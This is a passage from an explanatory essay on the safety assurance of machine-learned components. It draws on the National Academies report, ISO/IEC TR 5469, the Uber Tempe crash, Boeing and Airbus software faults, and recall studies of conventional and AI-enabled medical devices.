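The fullest statement of this position is the 2025 National Academies report. Its committee fits learned components into the usual steps of a safety assessment, from hazard analysis through safeguards and testing to maintenance. It also keeps the rule that testers should be separate from builders, so the testers of a learned component write their own data requirements and collect their own data. The committee suggests having several teams write the requirements independently, because agreement between them would be a sign that the requirements are right.

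The committee is less confident about the usual ways of checking code, which it says may not be sufficient for learned components. Mathematical proofs about networks cover only narrow kinds of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. The committee asks for several kinds of evidence that a conventional component would not need.

One is accuracy in each scenario. Training usually minimises the average error, which tends to reduce accuracy in rare situations in order to improve it in common ones. The committee would have engineers divide the operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and set an accuracy target for each. To estimate how much data a target requires, they can train on increasing amounts, plot the accuracy, and extend the curve to the target.

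Another is calibrated uncertainty. A component that reports 99% confidence should be right 99% of the time. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can then slow down and take more pictures as it gets closer.

Testers should also look for shortcuts. The committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Changing the backgrounds of test pictures can reveal such a shortcut.

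To show why better training alone won't be enough, the committee compares 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with the error rate of one in a billion that engineers commonly require of safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough, because the 97.0% belongs to a 2019 network that was allowed five guesses per picture, while aviation engineers usually state the one in a billion per flight hour. But the gap is large enough to support the committee's conclusion that engineers have to design systems that are safer than their learned parts.

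The committee also says that developers must redesign learned components to maintain verified accuracy throughout their operating conditions. It doesn't settle how much of a system's safety should come from the components and how much from the design around them.

### A loop for situations nobody foresaw

This evidence depends on the assumption that the training data vary in all the ways that matter. The committee says nobody can check this before release, so it proposes an "outer loop" that continues after the product is in use.

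If a new kind of delivery robot appeared on the streets, a self-driving car would first have to detect that the robot is unlike anything in its training data. Engineers would then work out what is new about it, collect pictures of it, and retrain the detector. They might also have to change the software that plans the car's path, since the robot may not move like a pedestrian or a car. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, quotes committee member Thomas Dietterich, who adds that the system must then be revalidated. The committee's formal finding ends with retraining, but revalidation matters because retraining can change the detector's outputs for other objects.

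Much of the loop resembles how pump makers already handle complaints. For learned components, the committee wants an independent body to analyse crashes and near misses, as happens in civil aviation, and rules that force manufacturers to upgrade products already in use. It also says existing requirements for updates will have to expand to cover maintaining learned models.

The first step, detecting novelty, is the weakest. Networks learn only the features they need for their training task, so they may not detect inputs that are new in other ways. A network trained to tell cars from lorries might learn only their size and shape, and then confidently label a burning car as a car. If the detector misses something new, the loop may not start until someone reports an incident. Novelty detectors can also reject too much, as SMIRK's did when it made the system miss more pedestrians.

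### Three classes of AI technology

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses the same problem by examining how far existing safety standards apply to AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI technology into three classes.

| Class | Can developers meet existing standards? | Example |
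| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Yes | A simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer sets by hand |
| II | Partly, with additional methods for the rest | A neural network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images |
| III | No, and no known methods fill the gap | A large language model that sets an infusion pump's dose |

The first two examples, both in Class II, come from the technical report. The language model is added here to illustrate Class III. It seems a fair example, because at the end of 2024 the National Academies committee judged that existing proof methods could not scale to provide meaningful safety guarantees for such models, and that the models were not yet ready for safety-critical applications. Class III reflects the methods known when the technical report came out, so a technology could move to Class II as methods improve.

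A component's class seems to depend more on whether people can understand it than on whether it was learned from data. If engineers can analyse and verify the parameters that training produced, they may be able to treat the model as Class I. A formula with two learned parameters could therefore follow an existing standard, while a network with millions could not. One product can also contain components of different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I even if the network is Class II.

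For Class II, the technical report suggests measures such as having two people independently label each training image and a third label a random 10%. It is less definite about how much evidence is enough. In its example of a warehouse robot that uses a network to judge distances and stops if something is too close, developers should set test plans and criteria for ending testing in advance, but the Bureau of Indian Standards text does not specify those criteria. Putting a component in Class II therefore shows that useful methods exist, but not that a particular developer has done enough.

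A successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to turn this advice into requirements. According to the German standards body DIN's project listing, *Artificial intelligence*, engineers are to use Part 1 alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 examples. The listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* shows that voting and comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, so the series was still unfinished then. Committees for road vehicles (ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800) and aviation (ED-324/ARP6983) have taken up related problems.

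### The last six seconds before the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report reconstructs what the driving system computed as the car approached her.

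| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects her for the first time |
| 5.2 | Other | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her; stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change of label, otherwise moving along the next lane |
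| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, with no room to steer around her; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
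| 0.02 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator began braking 0.7 seconds later.

A simple calculation shows which of these moments mattered most. The car had been travelling at about 20 metres per second. If it could brake at 7 m/s², its stopping distance was

20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

At 20 metres per second it would cover that distance in about 1.4 seconds. Ignoring the time brakes take to build up force, the car could have stopped if it had braked fully at any point until about 1.4 seconds before impact. With 1.2 seconds left, it was about 24 metres away and could no longer stop, but immediate full braking would have reduced its speed at impact:

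√(20² − 2 × 7 × 24) = 8 metres per second

That is about 18 mph, less than half the actual speed.

The labels came from the perception system. Its classifier was probably learned, since machine learning is "by far the most successful method" for building such systems, according to the National Academies committee. The classifier changed Herzberg's label repeatedly and never identified her as a pedestrian.

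The car's response to those labels depended on human design choices. When an object's label changed, the path-prediction software discarded that object's tracking history. The system had been detecting Herzberg for several seconds as she crossed the road, but each time it relabeled her, it treated her as stationary again. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

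Uber's engineers also chose to add the one-second delay, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the system held back its planned braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe.

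Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was simulating its own product, but the results suggest that the braking could have made a large difference.

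### Three explanations of the death

Someone who thinks the failures are the same in kind would blame the crash on faults in design and requirements. Uber's software was designed to discard the tracking history, and it handled people outside crosswalks badly because its requirements overlooked them. The Mars Polar Lander's software likewise followed a plan that had left something out. Uber later changed the system to keep the history, removed the delay, and left Volvo's emergency braking on, none of which required retraining a network.

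Someone who thinks the failures differ in kind would point to the labels. No written rule determined how the classifier should label a woman walking beside a bicycle, and no reviewer could have predicted from its parameters that it would keep changing its answer. Discarding the history might have done little harm if the labels had been stable. But the classifier's behaviour wasn't the whole cause, because different conventional software could have responded safely to the same labels.

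On the middle position, engineers should have expected some wrong labels and designed the car to stay safe despite them. Instead, the design let uncertainty about what was ahead keep the car from braking, and Uber had switched off an independent safeguard. In an ordinary hazard analysis, engineers could have asked what would happen if the label changed every half second. Testing the classifier on people pushing bicycles would have shown how often the label changed that quickly.

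The board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Among the contributing factors, it named Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks and its poor oversight of operators. These findings fit the middle position fairly well, since the operator was another safeguard and Uber had not ensured that she would work as one. But a single crash of a test car cannot show how often better system design would compensate for a learned component's errors.

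### Guarding a learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, and that this is infeasible for learned components. They conclude that engineers should trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with layers of simpler systems that guard it. Some of these guards can be conventional software checked to a high standard.

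Suppose a neural network recommends doses for an insulin pump. A short conventional program could refuse any dose above a limit that a doctor has set for the patient. Reviewers can read that program, trace it to a requirement, and test it at the limit. If the network recommends too much insulin, the argument that the pump will not exceed the limit still holds because it depends on that program. The program would not protect against too little insulin, so the engineers would need another safeguard for that hazard.

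The Bureau of Indian Standards text includes similar designs, in which a monitor can switch to a simpler back-up controller or a supervisor can keep the learned component's outputs within safe limits. It warns that limits can be too tight. If a supervisor allows only what a simple controller would have done anyway, the learned component adds little. A monitor must also act while the system can still reach a safe state, which for the car in Tempe meant while it still had room to stop.

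### When the guard also has to see

An insulin limit works because the proposed dose is a number that the guard can compare with a maximum. A guard that stops a car from hitting people needs their locations, and it may need a learned component to find them. The engineers would then have to show that this second learned component is reliable, which is the kind of problem they had hoped to avoid by adding a guard.

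The National Academies committee describes the same difficulty for systems that check whether a car is in the conditions it was designed for. If a car is allowed to drive itself only in clear weather, something has to detect fog. If a learned component does the detecting, its mistakes may allow the car to drive itself when it should not.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept the objection. They say many systems will need both guards and direct assurance of their learned components, in proportions that vary by system. Where a guard needs learned perception, they suggest reducing the trust placed in it, for example by using several different perception components, adding layers of defence, and dividing the operating conditions into small sets, which they call micro-ODDs. Once the guard has a model of its surroundings, conventional software can do the rest, such as calculating whether the car still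 has room to stop.

A guard may also have a simpler task than the system it protects. Uber's software tried to classify Herzberg and predict her path from that classification. A guard could have checked only whether a solid object was in the car's lane, or moving towards it, within stopping distance. Radar and lidar had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, so this check might have worked without the right label. But a guard that brakes for anything in the lane will sometimes brake for a plastic bag or a cloud of steam, and a driver following close behind may not be able to stop. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to prevent that sort of false alarm.

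## What recalls and safety directives show about conventional software

Judging whether learned components fail differently requires knowing how conventional software fails in products people already use. Recalls are the largest public source of evidence. The two main studies of medical recalls cover periods ending in 1997 and 2011, before neural networks became common in medical products, so nearly all the software failures in them must come from conventional software.

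### How a recall becomes a record

Most medical device recalls in the United States are voluntary. A company finds that its product is defective or breaks FDA's rules, decides to correct or remove it, and tells the agency. FDA rarely orders a recall. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013) explain in *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices* that the agency then sorts recalls by risk. Class I means a reasonable chance of serious harm or death, Class II temporary harm or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III that harm is unlikely.

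The public entry for a recall names the product and describes, in free text, the reason for the recall and the action taken. Researchers often have only a sentence or two about what went wrong inside the device. The FDA keeps reports of injuries and malfunctions in a separate database, and nothing reliably links those reports to the recall entries.

Car makers report recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Aviation regulators issue airworthiness directives, which are legally binding orders to inspect, repair or change an aircraft.

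### Fifteen years of faults in medical software

*Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (Wallace and Kuhn, 2001) covers 383 software-related recalls that the FDA recorded between 1983 and 1997. The devices included insulin pumps, pacemakers, ultrasound scanners and anaesthesia machines. The study remains useful because Wallace and Kuhn tried to classify the fault behind each recall as well as the symptom. The recall entries contained enough detail to classify 342 of the faults.

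| Fault class | Share of the 342 | Typical problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 43% | The program mishandles a value at the limit of its range |
| Calculation | 24% | A programmer enters a constant wrongly, or rounding loses precision |
| Change impact | 6% | An upgrade removes a function that used to work |
| Data | 5% | An invalid input stops the system |
| Requirements | 4% | Nobody specified what to do in an exceptional condition |
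| Eight smaller classes | 18% | Missing functions, bad timing, untested versions and others |

One of the logic faults was in a patient monitor with slots for two cartridges. If the second cartridge detected an artifact (a disturbance in the signal), the monitor did not sound its alarm for readings below the set levels. Another device lost power, got it back, and defaulted to "off", which gave the operator false information.

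One sentence is enough to say when each of these two devices will fail, as it is for the alarm clock that ignores daylight saving. For 109 of the faults, Wallace and Kuhn could count how many conditions had to occur together. But the faults may seem this simple partly because these are the ones people managed to describe. Many of the other entries gave the cause only as "software error", and some of those may have been faults that nobody could summarise.

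Only 4% of the faults are in the requirements class, which seems to contradict Leveson's claim that nearly all serious software accidents stem from flawed requirements. The monitor shows why the figure is unreliable. Perhaps nobody wrote a requirement for an artifact in the second slot, or the designers overlooked an existing requirement, or the design was right and a programmer got a condition wrong. The effect on the patient would have been the same in each case, and the recall entry doesn't establish which one occurred. Wallace and Kuhn class most such cases as logic faults because the device visibly failed there, but they warn that the source could have been requirements, design or code.

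If all the logic faults began as requirements errors, the share would be 43% + 4% = 47%. Wallace and Kuhn add that some calculation and omission faults may also have begun as requirements errors. The study therefore can't show whether requirements errors account for a small share of the faults or most of them. The uncertainty matters because the case that learned components fail in the same way relies heavily on conventional software having the same trouble with requirements.

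Wallace and Kuhn also considered how developers could have prevented or detected each fault. For a wrongly coded constant, they suggest reading the code and testing the unit that contains it. For a function lost in an upgrade, they suggest tracing what the change could affect and checking the result against the original specification. They could not find out whether the companies had already used these methods, so the recalls do not prove that they work. Still, all the suggested methods are familiar to conventional software engineers, and many require reading the code.

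The sample contains no failure that caused death or serious injury, so it leaves out the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software faults contributed to fatal overdoses in the 1980s. The faults behind the worst accidents might have a different mix of causes, which these percentages would not show.

### Many recalls, fewer devices

Alemzadeh and colleagues studied recalls from a later period, 2006 to 2011. They merged 13,413 records into 5,294 recalls by combining those that gave identical reasons. They then searched the reasons for 461 words that might indicate a computer problem, read the matching records, and added some software recalls that the search had missed. They found 1,210 computer-related recalls, a category that includes failures of batteries, circuits, sensors and screens, and attributed 778 of them to software.

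Software therefore accounted for 64.3% of computer-related recalls and 14.7% of all recalls. Wallace and Kuhn had put its share of all recalls at 6% for 1983 to 1991. The share probably rose because more devices came to contain software, though the two teams counted recalls differently.

Such figures can vary greatly with the definition used. An earlier study that Alemzadeh and colleagues cite attributed 33.4% of recalls from 1999 to 2005 to "software-based medical devices". That seems to be a count of recalled devices that contained software, whichever part was at fault. It would include a pump recalled because its battery caught fire, even if the pump's software worked perfectly.

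The team sorted the computer-related recalls into six failure modes, which describe what the device did wrong.

| Failure mode | Recalls | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation or output error | 335 | A system calculates the wrong drug dose |
| Device operation failure | 269 | An X-ray system locks up |
| Display or image error | 168 | A screen freezes |
| Treatment interruption or therapy failure | 150 | A defibrillator delivers its shock late |
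| Physical safety hazard | 91 | An examination table moves and nobody can stop it |
| Alarm or message error | 84 | An alarm stays silent |

The other 113 recalls had too little detail or fitted none of the six failure modes. These modes describe symptoms, so they are a poor guide to whether learned components fail for different reasons. A recall would probably be classed as a calculation or output error whether a neural network had measured a tumour wrongly or a formula had a misplaced decimal point.

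Counting devices instead of recalls makes software look much less important. The 1,210 recalls affected about 12 million devices, and software recalls accounted for only 19.2% of them. Each software recall affected roughly 3,000 devices on average, compared with about 22,000 for each of the other recalls.

The likely reason is that software problems often affect large, expensive machines. Among the recalls that Alemzadeh and colleagues considered safety-critical, 13 involved linear accelerators, the machines that deliver radiotherapy, and affected 4,415 devices. Another 15 involved infusion pumps and affected 945,300 devices. Counting devices gives the pump recalls more than 200 times the weight of the accelerator recalls, although a single accelerator may treat many patients over its life. Neither the number of recalls nor the number of devices measures how much harm software does.

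Software recalls were more frequent than other computer-related recalls, but a smaller share of them were in Class I, the FDA's class for the most dangerous cases. The FDA put 14 of the 778 software recalls (about 2%) in Class I, compared with 28 of the 432 other computer-related recalls (about 6%).

Companies dealt with 623 of the 778 software recalls by releasing a new version or a patch, and with another 130 by sending customers a warning or instructions. So most software recalls took nothing off the market. A program can sometimes work around a faulty part, and companies used software updates to deal with eight hardware recalls, so a software update is weak evidence that software caused the problem.

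Aviation records are easier to interpret, at least for the best-documented cases. The three cases below involve different sorts of error. They are too few to show how common each sort is, but they show how much information it takes to tell the sorts apart.

### The Boeing 787's 248-day limit

Each electrical generator on a Boeing 787 has a control unit with a software counter that runs while the power is on. After 248 days of continuous power, the counter overflows, meaning it passes the largest number it can hold. The unit then goes into a failsafe mode, and its generator stops supplying power.

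According to the directive in the Federal Register (2015), the official journal of the US government, an aircraft whose four main control units had all started together would lose all four at once. It would have no alternating current, whether parked or landing, and the pilots could lose control of the aircraft.

The directive doesn't give the size of the counter, but the number of days is a strong clue. A common type of counter, a signed 32-bit integer, can hold values up to 2,147,483,647. If it counts hundredths of a second, it will last for

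2,147,483,647 / (100 × 60 × 60 × 24) ≈ 248.6 days

The generator fault is best classed as a coding error. Presumably nobody wanted the generators to stop after eight months, and a reviewer who knew the counter's size and rate could have found the fault with simple arithmetic. This classification assumes that the requirements called for the unit to keep working that long. If they required only that it work for a single flight, the programmer met them and the omission was in the requirements.

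Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to switch the power off completely at least every 120 days, which it estimated would take an hour of work and cost $85 per aircraft. This left the code unchanged until new software was ready. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then gave airlines 12 months to install it.

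### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS acted when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were up, and a sensor indicated that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too steep.

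On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. A repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. The sequence after take-off went as follows:

1. The crew retracted the flaps, and MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds.
2. The pilots used switches on the control wheel to raise it again.
3. About five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS lowered the nose again, because the sensor still showed a steep angle.
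4. After the crew had briefly extended the flaps and retracted them again, this happened more than 20 times in six minutes.
5. The pilots did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the sea.

All 189 people on board died. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading set off MCAS, killing 157.

MCAS worked as designed. Its designers had specified that it should act on one sensor and start again after five seconds if the reading stayed high. Its failure was therefore an error of requirements, like that of the Mars Polar Lander.

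The mistake came earlier, in the hazard analysis. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", the second-lowest of four levels, and assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond at once. Its engineers tested that assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a broken sensor, so the test pilots never faced the shaking control column and the conflicting speed and altitude warnings that such a failure also causes. According to AINonline's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order Boeing 737 Max* (2020), a US inspector general found that engineers relied on a single sensor because Boeing's analysis had not treated the risk as catastrophic.

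Even so, "requirements error" doesn't cover everything that was wrong with the aircraft. In its review of the 737 MAX, the FAA (2020) identified seven safety issues. One was a warning that should have appeared whenever the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had rightly intended it for every aircraft, but in the finished product it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. Another issue was a gap in the maintenance instructions for the sensor. A recall database with a single field for "cause" could record only one of these problems.

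Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the angle became too steep, and to leave the pilots enough control to recover. The FAA's return-to-service directive (2020) required this software along with new crew procedures, rerouted wiring and a test of the sensors.

### The Airbus A320 and a software update

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising in clear, smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The plane lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the preliminary findings reproduced by the website NTSB Reports (2025).

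Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines to change the software on some aircraft before their next flight. Its alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), traced the problem to one type of elevator and aileron computer, which moves control surfaces on the tail and wings. The computer was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104, but not when running earlier versions on the same hardware, so the remedy was to go back to the previous version, L103+. Airbus (2025) estimated that around 6,000 aircraft might be affected.

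Software can make a computer more sensitive to radiation, as Dewi Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, explains. High-energy particles sometimes strike a chip and flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Engineers expect this, so they have several channels do the same calculation and compare results. They can also protect the data in software. On the Airbus A380's landing gear, Daniels and his colleagues stored three copies of each critical value so that the program could detect a damaged copy and restore it from the others.

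Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspects that L104 added a function without enough protection of this kind, and that the other channels did not check it. He calls this a guess, and the investigation was still open when he wrote.

On the evidence so far, this error arose from the interaction between software and hardware. The flipped bit was a random failure, since nobody can predict which aircraft a particle will hit, but it could move the aircraft only because of a weakness in every copy of L104, which is a systematic fault. Floridi and colleagues would expect a hardware cause when one copy of a program misbehaves and the others don't. There was one here, but Airbus removed the danger by changing the software.

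The A320 case will look more like the 737 MAX if investigators find that nobody required the new function to tolerate a flipped bit, and more like the 787 if they find that the requirement existed but a programmer missed it.

The official directives do not help classify the failure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) gives the possible cause as a "malfunction" of the computer and mentions neither software nor radiation. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) repeats that wording, as does the EASA directive's replacement, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). Only a separate notice on the EASA website attributes the problem to "a software update". A researcher who searched the directives for "software" would miss this case, which affected thousands of aircraft.

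### What the records leave out

Faults that developers find and fix before release rarely reach these databases. Recalls therefore show which faults escape a company's checks rather than all the faults its programmers make. If unit tests catch most wrong constants but few missing requirements, wrong constants will be rare among recalls even if programmers often type them. The recall record could be a poor guide to which practices are worth keeping, because it would contain few of the faults that a practice reliably prevents.

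The records also don't give failure rates. Companies recalled infusion pumps 15 times, but working out how often a pump fails per year of use would require knowing how many pumps were working, for how long, and how many failures nobody reported. Alemzadeh and colleagues found under-reporting and inconsistencies when they compared the FDA's two databases. For example, safety-critical recalls affected many radiology devices, but the team found very few reports of severe harm from computer problems in those devices. The machines may have injured few people, or hospitals may not have recognised the computer as the cause.

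Even the number of recalls depends on wording. Merging records with identical reasons makes sense when a company has recalled several models with the same defective part. But if the company words the reason slightly differently for two models, the same defect can be counted as two recalls.

Kinds of failure are hard to compare mainly because the manufacturer usually describes the cause. Wallace and Kuhn had no access to the companies and relied on what the companies had told the FDA. A company has to explain the recall and what customers should do, which takes much less investigation than finding out why its engineers made the mistake. "Software error" is enough to justify a patch. Lawyers may also prefer that wording to admitting that the company never considered the hazard, though the records don't show how often that happens.

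The 737 MAX failure is unusually well documented because two crashes led several governments to investigate, and the FAA alone spent more than 60,000 hours on its review. Without those investigations, the entry might have read "erroneous sensor input causes unintended nose-down movement; install new software". That would be accurate but would omit the untested assumption about pilots, and a researcher could reasonably have filed it under hardware, logic or requirements.

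## What recalls show about medical devices that contain learned models

Companies have now recalled enough AI-enabled medical devices for researchers to compare these recalls with recalls of conventional devices. The two groups of recalls might differ if learned components fail in unfamiliar ways. But the recall entries for AI-enabled devices are as brief as those for conventional software, and they seldom show whether the learned component was at fault.

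*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. It covers devices cleared through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It compares 162 recalls of devices on the FDA's list of AI-enabled products with 9,639 software-related recalls and with 43,100 recalls of all 510(k) devices except the AI-enabled ones.

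| Recorded cause | AI-enabled devices | Software-related | All 510(k) devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software design | 42% | 32% | 7% |
| All software causes | 46% | 39% | 9% |
| Under investigation by the company | 23% | 6% | 9% |
| Changes to software, process, supplier or label | 7% | 5% | 5% |

Software design is the most common cause in both the AI-enabled and the software-related groups. Chen and colleagues also found that the leading causes were fairly similar in all three groups, though their proportions differed. Someone who thinks learned components fail like other software could take this as support.

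The differences between the groups are hard to interpret. The 7% for changes comes from only 11 recalls, about three more than there would have been at the software-related group's rate. Another 37 recalls (23%) are under investigation, and the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that the FDA can change a recorded cause until it closes the recall. If all 37 turn out to have software causes, software's share of the AI-enabled recalls will rise from 46% to 69%.

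A more basic problem is that Chen and colleagues selected the software-related group partly by recorded cause. The FDA has no label for software recalls, so they searched for the word "software" in several fields, including the recorded cause. Every recall with a cause such as "software design" therefore entered the group. This group and the group of all 510(k) devices each contain 3,715 recalls with software causes. Chen and colleagues treat this match as a sign that their search missed nothing, but a search that included the recorded cause was almost certain to produce it.

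The number of other recalls in the group depended on the search. The other recalls included 775 for materials or components that did not meet their specifications. If a narrower search had found about 8,000 recalls, software would have been the cause of 46% of them, the same share as for AI-enabled devices.

The paper also contains two misprints. It gives 91 as the total for software design and device design among AI-enabled recalls, although 68 and 13 add up to 81, and in one place it prints 9,369 instead of 9,639. The percentages beside both match the correct numbers, so the misprints do not affect the comparison.

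### A list of causes without training data

The FDA's list has 42 possible causes of a recall. They include employee error, storage and mixed-up labels, but not unsuitable training data, distribution shift (a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use) or an error by a trained model.

Suppose a program that reads chest X-rays misses pneumonia in older patients because its training data contained too few of them. The company would probably choose "software design" as the cause of the recall, or perhaps "device design" or "other". The 68 AI-enabled recalls under software design could therefore include dozens of such failures or none. Software design would top the list either way, so the similar ranking is poor evidence that the failures are alike.

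Regulators have already addressed this gap in another kind of record, the adverse-event report, which describes injuries and malfunctions. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum publishes codes for these reports, and its coding guide, IMDRF (2026), includes an example much like the one above. An AI program fails to flag pneumonia in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who ends up in intensive care. Investigators find that the training data under-represented elderly patients with other illnesses. The problem is also a regression, because it occurs only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve detection of other conditions.

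The guide has two codes for this case, one for a training or validation problem and one for a cause traced to that process. Neither is new this year, since the IMDRF (2026) release notes do not list them among the additions. According to Citeline's *Adverse Event Codes From IMDRF Now Used By FDA's eMDR System*, the FDA's electronic reporting system accepts IMDRF codes. A company could therefore attribute an injury to training data in an adverse-event report but have to choose a vaguer cause when it recalls the same device.

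Better codes help only if someone finds the cause. In another of the guide's examples, a glucose monitor shows 9.0 when a blood test shows 21.0. The user does not return the monitor or supply its lot number, so the investigators confirm the complaint but cannot explain it. A company with a faulty X-ray program may retrieve the software more easily, but it would still need to compare the program's errors across groups of patients to find the gap in the training data.

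### Scanners with a learned part

A recall of an AI-enabled device may have nothing to do with AI. If a scanner uses a neural network to sharpen its images, the whole scanner can be on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, and a recall for a loose bolt would count as a recall of an AI-enabled device. Among the 162 recalls that Chen and colleagues examined, 22 had causes related to the design or control of a process, and another four involved mixed-up or unsuitable materials.

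*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a better indication of how much the hardware matters. The researchers followed 903 AI-enabled devices up to August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standalone software | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |
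| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information about clinical studies missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Companies recalled devices that combined software with hardware almost six times as often as standalone software. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the devices, the combined devices still had about 4.5 times the risk of recall at any given time, with a plausible range from 1.9 to 10.7.

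Standalone software has no motors or sensors to go wrong, so its low recall rate suggests that many of these recalls came from parts of the machines other than the learned models. But companies can often correct standalone software with an ordinary update, which may never enter the recall database, so the low rate could partly reflect easy repairs.

The study also examined what had gone wrong with the devices, using reports from the United States and safety notices from 18 European countries. Its category for software problems covers both written programs and AI systems, so it cannot separate the two. Problems with how people used the device were more strongly associated with recall than software problems were. Ren and colleagues suggest that people may have used devices in situations the developers had not tested, but a confusing screen could also cause such problems.

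### Early recalls and missing clinical tests

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2024 search of the FDA's recall records for 950 AI-enabled devices. The search found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices. Each event pairs one device with one recall number, so a single problem can produce several events. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's figures.

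Of the 182 events, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors. This category describes a symptom, like the failure modes that Alemzadeh and colleagues used, so conventional software or hardware could equally have caused these errors, even though they may resemble those of a learned model.

Lee and colleagues found that 43.4% of the recall events happened within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. The age of the devices probably explains part of the difference. A device cleared in late 2023 had been on sale for only about a year when the researchers looked, so any recall they found had to be early.

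Using a method that allows for these differences in follow-up, they also estimated that companies recalled 3.4% of devices at least once within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. The risk was about 3.4 percentage points in the first year, 1.6 a year over the next two, and 0.9 a year over the two after that. The early concentration of recalls seems real, although the study has no matching estimate for conventional devices. Early recalls could be more common because hospitals' patients differed from the training data, or because the first customers found ordinary bugs.

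Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.7. Odds are the number of recalled devices divided by the number not recalled. The estimate adjusts for manufacturer type, clearance period and medical specialty, but not for whether the device included hardware.

That omission may matter. In the figures from Ren and colleagues, the odds of recall without a clinical study, compared with the odds with one, were

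(17 / 201) ÷ (13 / 492) ≈ 3.2

This is close to what Lee and colleagues found. But the gap was much smaller once Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and many other characteristics. For a typical radiology machine with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates were very uncertain. Some of the apparent benefit of clinical testing may come from differences between scanners and standalone software. But their statistical method is designed to shrink weak associations, so it may understate the benefit.

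Either way, a link between missing clinical tests and recalls would not distinguish learned components from conventional ones, because conventional devices might show the same link and neither study compared the two. The link does give some support to the middle position that the finished component needs to be tested under realistic conditions.

### Reports of injuries and malfunctions

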